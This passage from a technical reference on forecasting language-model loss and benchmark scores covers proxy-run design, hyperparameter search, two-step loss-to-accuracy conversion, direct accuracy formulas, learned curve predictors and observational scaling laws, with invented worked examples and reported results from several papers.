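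The errors behind this average varied a lot between benchmarks. Proxy metrics were the most accurate on five of the ten, including MMLU, where they missed by 0.1 points. But they missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the compute curve was almost exact. On ARC Easy they missed by 4.9 points, while predictions from loss missed by 0.1.

More importantly, the early and late measurements came from the same training run. Forecasting within a run is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue it, but it does not show that the method can extrapolate from small models to a larger one. The paper also did not test score forecasts on the hard reasoning benchmarks used to rank 18 models.

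### Predicting one score and deciding on another

Smooth metrics are easier to predict, but decisions usually depend on less smooth ones. A customer wants to know how often a model's programs will run, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. A safety team wants to know whether a model can complete an attack, and the average probability of each step is only indirect evidence of that.

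When a developer is choosing between two recipes, a smooth metric may be enough if it has ranked earlier models in the same order as the real test. To forecast the test score itself, the developer has to convert the metric into that score, which can magnify errors. In the ten-token example, a forecast per-token accuracy of 0.90 ± 0.02 becomes an exact-match score anywhere from 0.28 to 0.43. The same uncertainty around 0.50 would hardly matter, because the exact-match score would be close to zero either way. The conversion is least reliable where the score is rising quickly, and decisions often depend on scores in that range.

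The forecaster can make the conversion easier by choosing a metric closer to the final score. Wu and Lo found that accuracy is almost linear in their continuous score, so they could fit the conversion on models below the jump. But their score compares the right option with the wrong ones, which weakens its link with compute. Log-likelihood follows compute closely but is a poor predictor of whether the model will pick the right option.

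A forecaster can also keep the rough metric and measure it more precisely. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend this for people who prefer such metrics, but warn that it may take a lot of test data. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need 10,000 attempts to produce about ten successes, and even then the estimated success rate would typically be off by about a third.

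## Training the small models

After choosing a score, the forecaster trains small models to measure it on. They have to decide how many sizes to train, how many tokens to train each one on, how large to make the biggest and how much of the budget to spend. Bhagia's team used only 16 models. Lourie and colleagues trained almost 3,500 at four very small sizes to find out why scaling laws fitted to small models are so often unreliable.

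### Sizes and token counts

Lourie and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions during the research and kept models with 268 million for the final test. Because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, going from 34 to 268 million parameters meant extrapolating to 64 times as much compute.

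Each main run used 32 tokens per parameter, so the smallest models got about 134 million tokens and the largest about 8.6 billion. If every proxy run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size and data terms of the formula shrink together and are hard to separate in the fit. The researchers therefore measured each model at eight token counts. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, saved the model after each eighth of the run, and continued training each saved copy in a short branch where the learning rate fell almost to zero. This took as much compute as 2.1 main runs, while eight separate runs would have taken as much as 5.6.

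The branches also avoid Kaplan's mistake with learning-rate schedules. Adding the branches cut the law's squared error on the test models by 98%. The two shortest token counts still fitted the formula poorly, so the researchers discarded them. How they counted parameters mattered much less, since all six definitions they tried gave a reasonable law.

### Tuning

*Hyperparameters* are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). Hoffmann's formula describes the best loss a model of a given size can reach, so a badly tuned proxy run produces a data point whose loss is too high.

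Lourie and colleagues drew values for seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges and fitted the law to the best result at each size and token count. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, it was still too noisy to estimate reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 configurations per size gave an accurate one.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random configurations, the chance that at least one falls in this range is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. Light tuning therefore tends to understate how good small models can be more than it does for larger ones, which distorts the slope of the curve. Even 0.1 bits is a loose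 standard, because the well-tuned law's typical error on the test models was about 0.0045 bits.

The number of hyperparameters that matter independently also falls as models grow, from about two in the smallest models to one in larger ones. In an idealised calculation that ignores random variation between runs, trying 100 configurations when there are two such hyperparameters gets as close to the best loss as trying 14 when there is one, or 858 when there are three.

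Small models take little compute to train. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Training 256 configurations at all four fitting sizes takes about a third of the compute of that one run.

The figure of 256 isn't a universal requirement, because the search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a developer who already knows roughly which values work would waste fewer runs. But fixing the settings is also risky. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the shape and learning rate of models with up to 2 billion parameters and found that these choices changed the recommendations drawn from the fitted law.

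### Why good fits diverge

Even with thorough tuning, a scaling law becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law several times, using a different sample of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters each time. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss (E in Hoffmann's formula).

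An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose a forecaster trains three proxy runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and fits the three-constant formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's loss. The two fits below differ only in the loss of the middle run, by 0.01 nats:

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss, first fit | Loss, second fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 3.50 | 3.50 |
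| 10 (measured) | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| 100 (measured) | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.90 | 1.60 |

The forecasts differ by about 0.02 nats at ten times the largest proxy run's compute and 0.08 at a thousand times, while the estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.30. Small models whose loss is still falling quickly provide little information about the irreducible loss, because the curve has to start flattening before anyone can estimate where it will stop.

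Assumptions about irreducible loss also affect comparisons between recipes. Lourie and colleagues compared placing normalisation layers before and after the main operations. Placing them after appeared to become better at sizes larger than any they had trained if each placement could have its own irreducible loss, but placing them before stayed better if both shared the same one. Because the long-range result depended on this assumption, they gave more weight to results near the sizes they had trained and to how difficult each design was to tune.

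### The Delphi forecast

The Delphi runs show that, with careful design, a loss forecast can come within 0.2% when extrapolated 300× past the fit. Held and the Marin community described the runs in a 2026 post on Open Athena's website, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

Marin's team trained models of several sizes at each of a series of fixed compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At a fixed budget, a model that is too large gets too few tokens, and one that is too small can't make full use of the tokens it gets, so the best size is in between. Marin reports that one run at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP had 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. That would be a strange model to build for use, but the run helps to locate the best size. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the 25-billion-parameter target run got 628 billion tokens, or 25 per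 parameter. At that ratio, a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP would be enough to train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters.

Delphi also handled tuning differently from Lourie and colleagues. It sets the hyperparameters by rule as models grow, including a correction that lowers the learning rate for longer runs. For the target run, this correction alone multiplies the learning rate by about 0.19. The optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, keeps each main block of them at a fixed overall magnitude. This removes the need to tune *weight decay*, a setting that normally limits their growth. The forecast therefore tests the rules as well as the curve, because a learning rate that suited the small runs but not the target run would have raised the target run's final loss.

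An error of 0.2% looks smaller than it is because much of the loss is irreducible and easy to predict. In the 7-billion-parameter example from the start of this reference, the error would be 0.004 nats, or 1.7% of the loss that more training could still remove, which is still very accurate.

Marin used the same runs to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but its model cards don't include the error of those forecasts. According to the cards, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP. The largest budget used for fitting was smaller than that, so the team needed other developers' models to convert probabilities into accuracy.

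Marin has since repeated the exercise on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The actual loss was lower, which is good for the model but still a forecasting error.

### Choosing which runs to pay for

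Some proxy runs influence a forecast more than others. If the irreducible loss is known, the formula becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. For four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, Lourie and colleagues calculate weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest to largest. Extending their calculation to a setup like Delphi's, with four sizes spread over a hundredfold range of compute and a target 300 times beyond the largest, gives weights of about −1.3, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.8. A 1% error in the largest run's reducible loss would then change the target's forecast reducible loss by about 1.8%.

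Under the assumptions of Lourie and colleagues, the best plan spends most of the compute near the top of the range of model sizes. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as one at the size below, the largest size gets about 3.2 times as much compute as the next largest, spread over a fifth fewer runs. The smallest size still matters, but its runs are so small that hundreds of them use little of the compute budget. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this plan.

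AI agents given a similar choice tend to buy too cheaply. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems a priced catalogue of training runs that other researchers had already completed. The agents bought the results they wanted, fitted a formula to them and predicted the results of larger runs that were not for sale. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average of the test results, and negative for worse ones.

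When the agents got all the data for free, the systems' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to buy it, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of runs that scored zero or below, or produced no score, rose from 11% to 32%. Agents that bought the whole catalogue did about as well as those that got it for free, so the drop came from what the other agents chose to buy. Meng and colleagues made the tasks hard by keeping only those on which a standard power law did poorly. Some tasks also involved image or protein models, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurate an ordinary loss forecast would be.

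In one failure, an agent bought eight runs in each of four cheap model families and two small runs in each of 14 others. It assumed that all the families improved at the same rate. It spent 4.4% of the catalogue's total cost and scored −10.8. The 14 families with two runs each accounted for 96% of the squared error. The agent could have tested its assumption by buying a few larger runs from those families.

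Meng and colleagues also fitted one standard formula to runs chosen by simple rules. With 2% of the total cost, buying the cheapest runs in every family gave a median score of −1.46, while buying runs across each family's price range gave about zero. Even with that spread, 2% was too little for a useful forecast. The same formula reached 0.455 with all the data. Spending more didn't guarantee a better score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score, 0.57, and typically spent 4% of the total, while DeepSeek V4 Flash typically spent 18% and scored 0.24.

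### Signs of a bad set of proxy runs

A forecaster can test how much a forecast depends on each proxy run by leaving out one run at a time and refitting. Removing the largest run will usually change the forecast most, but if the change is too large for the decision being made, the forecast depends too heavily on one measurement. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about giving Delphi models a further stage of training, lets readers try this. Without the largest of the small runs, its predictions at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse, and removing more runs makes the fit fail. The test requires more runs than the curve has constants. A three-constant curve passes exactly through three points like those in the invented example, so a perfect fit there is no evidence that the curve is right.

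Signs of poor tuning appear in the results of the hyperparameter search. If doubling the number of configurations still lowers the best loss noticeably, the search hasn't finished. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the tested range, the true optimum may be outside it. Lourie and colleagues also check that good configurations become more common as models grow, because otherwise settings that work in the proxy runs may not transfer to the target.

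To check whether the range of sizes is too narrow, the forecaster can fix the irreducible loss at several plausible values and refit the other constants each time. In the invented example, the fits with irreducible losses of 1.60 and 1.90 nats both match the proxy runs to within 0.01 nats, but their forecasts differ by 0.08 nats at 100,000 times the smallest run's compute. At 1,000 times the smallest run's compute, the two fits differ by about 0.02 nats, so a fourth run there could help distinguish them if measurements are accurate to about 0.01 nats.

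## From compute to loss to task score

Once the proxy runs have finished, forecasters use the results to predict the target run's task score. Most do this in two steps. They first predict the target's loss from its parameter and token counts, or from its compute, and then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to the proxy runs.

Loss changes smoothly with scale, so a few runs are enough to estimate its curve. The relationship between loss and accuracy is less regular, but every checkpoint saved from the proxy runs has both a loss and an accuracy. The forecaster can therefore fit that relationship to hundreds of points without more training.

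### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that proxy runs of up to 10²² FLOP on a four-option test give these two curves:

task loss = 0.60 + 0.9 × (C/10²⁰)^(−0.15)

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + exp(8 × (task loss − 0.95)))

The irreducible part of the loss curve is 0.60. The accuracy curve is a *sigmoid*, or S-shaped curve. It starts at the chance level of 25%, rises fastest at a loss of 0.95 and levels off at 95%.

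| Compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Effect of a 0.03 error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (proxy run) | 1.500 | 25.8% | 0.2 points |
| 10²¹ (proxy run) | 1.237 | 31.4% | 1.4 points |
| 10²² (proxy run) | 1.051 | 46.6% | 3.6 points |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.919 | 64.3% | 4.1 points |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.826 | 76.1% | 3.3 points |

For a target run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the forecast is a loss of 0.826 and an accuracy of about 76%. If the loss turns out 0.03 higher or lower, accuracy changes by about 3 percentage points.

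The conversion can also fail even when the loss forecast is perfect. These proxy runs reach only 47% accuracy, so they provide very little information about where the sigmoid levels off. A different sigmoid, with a ceiling of 80%, a steepness of 8.55 and a midpoint of 1.00, stays within about 0.2 points of the original across the range of the proxy runs, a difference too small to detect with any run in the table. Its forecast for the target is 70%, which differs from the original forecast by six points, about twice the effect of the error in loss.

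### Predicting an average over tasks

An average over many benchmarks is the easiest score to forecast this way. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. Their intermediate measure was loss on C4, a standard collection of web text. They predicted it from compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

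L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

This is Hoffmann's formula rewritten, assuming the size and data terms have the same exponent. The M^η term is the penalty for having few parameters, and the M^(−η) term is the penalty for having few tokens. Changing M moves the curve up or down but does not change its slope on logarithmic axes. A forecaster can therefore use proxy runs with 20 tokens per parameter, plus at least one with a much higher ratio, to predict the loss of a small model trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.

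For the conversion they fitted the average error rate, meaning the share of questions that a model gets wrong:

error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Each further drop in loss on this curve removes more errors than an equal drop before it, so it doesn't level off at low loss as a sigmoid does. The error rate stops falling only because L cannot go below E.

Gadre and colleagues used five small models, trained with 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. To predict task error from loss, they added a proxy run with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounted for over 90% of the new total of 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then predicted the average task error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as all the proxy runs together.

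The average covers 17 of 46 tasks. It includes a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points, which excludes tasks that small models cannot yet do. The paper warns that individual tasks can be hard to predict, and a later re-analysis of all 46 found that many do not follow such a curve. Averaging also hides errors. If 17 forecasts each missed by 5 points in random directions, their average would typically miss by only 1.2 points. The compute figures also leave out a search over 435 small models to find good settings, which a developer starting from nothing would need to run too.

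### Predicting one benchmark at a time

Meta's Llama team used the two-step method to predict how a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, would score on a single benchmark, ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). According to Bhagia and colleagues, the team mapped compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, then related that to accuracy. To choose its training data, Meta also trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do on it, and then checked the most promising mixture by training a larger model.

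ARC Challenge scores are easy to forecast for a model this big. After post-training, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 94.8%. The sigmoid is almost flat that close to the ceiling, so even a poor loss forecast gives a nearly correct score. A successful forecast on ARC Challenge would therefore be weak evidence that the method works on a benchmark where the target model will score 50%.

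Bhagia and colleagues tested the method harder by forecasting eight benchmarks separately. In 16 proxy runs, they trained models of each of four sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. These targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest proxy run.

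They fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss, measured in bits per byte of the correct answer so that the choice of tokeniser matters less. They then fitted a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 runs. To make this second fit more stable, they averaged neighbouring checkpoints, discarded the first 10% of each run and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. Adding that point meant assuming the accuracy ceiling, which was unknown in the worked example, rather than measuring it.

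The table gives the errors in percentage points. The columns headed "web text" replace task loss with loss on C4 in the same procedure.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, web text | 13B, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
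| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The predictions were very accurate for four of the benchmarks but inaccurate for the two ARC tests. The tasks with large errors mostly had scores that fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, so benchmark noise partly explains the errors.

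The same ladder also gave forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the largest proxy run. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder increased errors more. When the proxy runs used 0.1% of the 7B target's compute instead of 3.2%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%. For a fixed compute budget, making the proxy models larger helped more than training them for longer.

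For the forecasts in the table, Bhagia and colleagues had the model score each answer's text separately and took the most probable one. Both target models scored only about 50% on MMLU in this format. Benchmarks like MMLU more often list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, which makes performance harder to predict because models answer at chance until they have several billion parameters. To forecast scores in the letter format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the target runs, up to about halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way for the 13B. The errors were then 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the developer has already spent much of the money by that stage.

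### How errors in loss turn into errors in accuracy

The steeper the sigmoid, the more an error in predicted loss changes predicted accuracy. With the constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes predicted accuracy by at most 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA. HellaSwag is the most sensitive, but its accuracy forecast was still good because the loss forecast for the 7B model was only 0.3% off. On CommonsenseQA the loss forecast was 11.7% off, but the accuracy forecast missed by only 3.1 points because the curve is flat.

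The errors from the two steps can also add up or partly cancel. For the 7B model on ARC Challenge, the loss forecast was off by 7.0%, and the accuracy predicted from the model's *true* loss was off by 7.6%. Using both steps together produced an error of 16.9%. On Social IQa, the separate errors were 4.3% and 4.7%, but they partly cancelled, so the final forecast was only 2.0% off. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test that the researchers left out of the main results because they considered it too noisy, had errors of 11.4% and 4.3% and a final error of 1.8%.

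An accurate forecast of the final score doesn't show that both steps work, because errors in the loss forecast and in the conversion from loss to score can cancel. Errors that cancel for one target may add up for the next, so anyone testing the method on past models should check the two steps separately.

### Which loss to use in the middle

In the table, web-text loss does better than task loss on average, which counts slightly against the idea of a task-specific measure. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss. They point out that it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least random error, and that web-text loss may be a poor guide to tasks that look nothing like web text. I find the argument reasonable but not decisive. Eight benchmarks and two closely related targets are too few to show much about which loss is better in general, and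 choosing the better one for each benchmark after seeing the results would not be forecasting.

They also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, which seems the obvious response to Schaeffer's finding that accuracy depends on them. When the true loss was known, this version predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, against 3.6% for the original loss. But its forecasts were worse overall, missing MMLU by 9.0 and 10.4 points. This loss varies over a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, 0.69 nats corresponds to random guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so for the 13B model an error of 0.6% in the loss forecast became 2.9% in the score.

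Another option is to keep ordinary loss but give some tokens more weight than others. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does this because most tokens in a text reveal little about a particular skill. In a worked solution to a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, predicting the colour that someone ends up with takes reasoning, while predicting the punctuation does not. The method learns a weight for every token in 550 sample texts, takes the weighted average loss and converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid. It alternates between fitting the sigmoid to models whose accuracy is known and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error.

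They learned the weights from smaller published models and tested them on larger ones, most with 20 to 72 billion parameters. Converted from mean squared errors into typical errors in points, the results were:

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
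| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The large errors in the last column don't necessarily contradict Bhagia's results. Bhagia's proxy runs and targets shared one data mixture, while the models here came from several developers. Ge and colleagues suspect that the loss on a correct answer depends heavily on each developer's training data.

Plain loss did better than weighted loss on HellaSwag. Learning the weights also requires real benchmark scores from many models, and the sample texts came from the benchmarks themselves. They also tested the method on two series of their own models with different data mixtures. The typical error was around 1 point, but they had included early checkpoints from both series when learning the weights.

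### Skipping the loss

If the conversion causes so much trouble, a forecaster might prefer to extrapolate accuracy directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for this with a formula that has only two constants:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If chance accuracy is 25%, an accuracy of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. The formula gives an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

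Krajewski and colleagues use almost the same formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score, but they take the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Their version forecasts the ordinary score that people quote, and a single problem that no small model solves no longer makes the value infinite.

They ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they trained at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. They fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

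The formula's average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was most accurate on SciQ, a set of science questions, with an error of 0.5 points, and on ARC Challenge, with 0.7. Its error was 3.0 points on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. On two coding tests, HumanEval and LBPP, it was off by 1.7 and 1.5 points, though models do so poorly on LBPP that 1.5 points is 13% of the score. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a higher average error, 2.5 points. It was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, but its errors on some of the others were larger.

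Krajewski and colleagues then fitted two-step forecasts to their own data. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 for a two-step method with a straight-line conversion and 4.7 for one with a sigmoid. They attribute the larger misses to compounding errors, because the conversion to accuracy amplifies any inaccuracy in the predicted loss. They cite cases such as ARC Challenge, where the two-step sigmoid fitted the small runs better than the bent curve did but extrapolated worse.

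The averages support that account less clearly. The two-step sigmoid also fitted the small runs worse than the direct formula, with a typical error of 1.7 points against 1.1, so some of its disadvantage was there before any extrapolation. The number of constants may matter more than the number of steps. The two-step method has seven constants, three in the power law for loss and four in the sigmoid, while the direct formula has two. Bhagia and colleagues tried merging their own two steps into one formula with seven constants, fitted to only the 16 finished runs, and got worse forecasts on four of eight benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. Predicting scores without the intermediate loss step gave no advantage in that test, presumably because the formula was still too flexible for so few points.

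The errors in the two papers aren't comparable either, because Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by less than a factor of 7, while Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated by factors of 80 and 200. Nobody has shown that the direct formula stays within 2 points when extrapolating that far.

On the same data from the worked example, the direct method predicts an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 76% from the two-step method. The direct method discards the run at 10²⁰ FLOP because it is less than 1 point above chance. The other two runs have Q values of 0.085 and 0.288, so −log Q (with natural logarithms) falls from 2.46 to 1.25, or by about half, when compute increases tenfold. Extending this trend over another hundredfold increase in compute brings −log Q to 0.32, which gives a Q of 0.73 and the accuracy of about 80%. The formula has two constants and is fitted to two points, so it would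 fit perfectly even if it were wrong.

The gap would grow with more compute, because the direct formula approaches 100% while the two-step curves in the example cannot pass 91%, the accuracy at the irreducible loss. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of the direct formula with a lower ceiling to account for mislabeled and ambiguous questions, but it adds a constant that is hard to estimate from small models.

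The paper also gives a version for developers who vary the number of tokens per parameter, which replaces A / C^α with A / N^α + B / D^β. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Another version predicts how often a model solves a HumanEval problem at least once in k attempts. Its error was 2.8 points on runs with more compute or more attempts than those used for fitting.

Compute predicts task scores poorly once the data changes, whichever version the forecaster uses. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, the models scored at chance on mathematics and code. The formula still fitted eight other tasks, but with new constants for the new data. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources, and the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH at the same compute. A forecast from compute therefore holds for only one data mixture,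 and a developer who changes the mixture has to repeat the proxy runs.

### Learning from other training runs

All these methods assume a particular shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents NeuNeu, a small neural network released in January 2026 that instead learns the shapes from past training runs. Its training data consisted of 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 public runs. The runs covered 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

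NeuNeu forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. NeuNeu uses these probabilities individually rather than averaging them into one loss. It returns a median forecast and a range for any later point in the run.

The target run must therefore already have started, so NeuNeu can help someone decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. In the tests, NeuNeu received the first 20% of each run and predicted the other 80%. For Bhagia's 7B target, 20% of the run would take about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, six times as much as the entire ladder of proxy runs.

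NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points over the 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid from loss to accuracy fitted separately to each task. The sigmoid was fitted without the target model's accuracy, but its predictions used the target's true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. NeuNeu used the target's early accuracy instead. The 1.99-point average probably understates the error at the end of the run, because it includes every checkpoint after the first 20%, and those soon after the last observed point are easy to predict.

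Most of the improvement came from the accuracy curves, since a version of the network that received no token probabilities achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. But the target's early accuracy isn't enough by itself. An existing network that predicts learning curves in general, but wasn't trained on language models, was given the same 20% and did only about as well as the sigmoid.

The gains varied by benchmark. NeuNeu's error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 2.0 on MMLU, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 for the sigmoid. On BoolQ its error was 5.3 points, slightly more than that of a bent power law. It did better than the other methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on one whose architecture was not in its training data. It also kept its accuracy on 13 tasks held out of its training data.

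NeuNeu's ranges were close to calibrated, with 77.6% of the true scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. In 76.6% of comparisons between two partly trained models, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score on a task, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. A developer who trained both models a fifth of the way and relied on NeuNeu's prediction would therefore still pick the wrong one almost a quarter of the time. All the tasks were classification tests, so there is no evidence yet that NeuNeu works on code or written answers.

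### Choosing a method

The direct formula is the natural first choice when the recipe is fixed, the proxy runs already score well above chance, and the target is perhaps ten times larger. It also suits coding tests and free-form answers, where many answers can be correct and it isn't obvious which text to measure a task loss on.

Forecasting in two steps, from compute to task loss and then from loss to accuracy, makes more sense when most of the proxy runs score close to chance. The direct formula has to discard those runs, even though their task loss may still be falling steadily. Unlike the direct formula, the loss forecast also helps the developer find the cause of a missed prediction once the target run is under way. If the loss is higher than predicted, the developer can look for a fault in training. If the loss is as predicted but accuracy isn't, the error is probably in the conversion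 from loss to accuracy.

For a run that has already started, NeuNeu or a similar method is probably better than either, provided that the task resembles the tasks it was trained on. A developer could use proxy runs to decide whether to start the target run, then use the first fifth of that run to revise the forecast.

Fitting both formulas to the same proxy runs takes almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to report only one. In the worked example, the two sigmoids gave 70% and 76% for the same target, and the direct formula gave 80%. A developer can't tell from these forecasts whether the model will pass 75%, and the most useful next step would be another proxy run at around 10²³ FLOP. The three forecasts at that scale are about 62%, 64% and 65%, so the run would mainly test the lower sigmoid ceiling, and only if the benchmark is large enough to measure a difference of 2 or 3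 points.

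## Predicting from other developers' published models

Outside forecasters usually have to rely on published models, whose training recipes differ so much that compute alone predicts task performance poorly. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B took slightly less compute and scores 69%.

This problem is avoided by staying within one *family*, a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. However, a typical family has only three to five models, too few for a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled many families. They assume that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capabilities, but that models with the same capabilities get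 the same task scores, whichever family they belong to.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. Most of the scores came from public leaderboards, and less than 1% were missing.

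Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the eight columns contain a lot of overlapping information. *Principal component analysis* compresses them into a few components. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models and the first three together for about 97%, so three capability scores replace each model's eight benchmark scores. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

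Within a family, a capability score S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

Each model family has its own constants θ and ν, which describe its efficiency. For the first component, the line explains over 90% of the variation within each family that the researchers could compare. It fits the other two components less closely.

A sigmoid then converts the three capability scores into a score on the target task:

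task score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

The forecaster fits β₁, β₂, β₃ and α to models that already have scores on the target test, and uses the same values for every model family. If one developer's models show where performance on a task starts to rise sharply, the forecaster can apply this to another developer's models, even if all of those still fail the task.

Because each capability score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the forecaster can also write the sum inside the sigmoid directly in terms of benchmarks. For two-digit multiplication, Ruan and colleagues published this version, with every score between 0 and 1:

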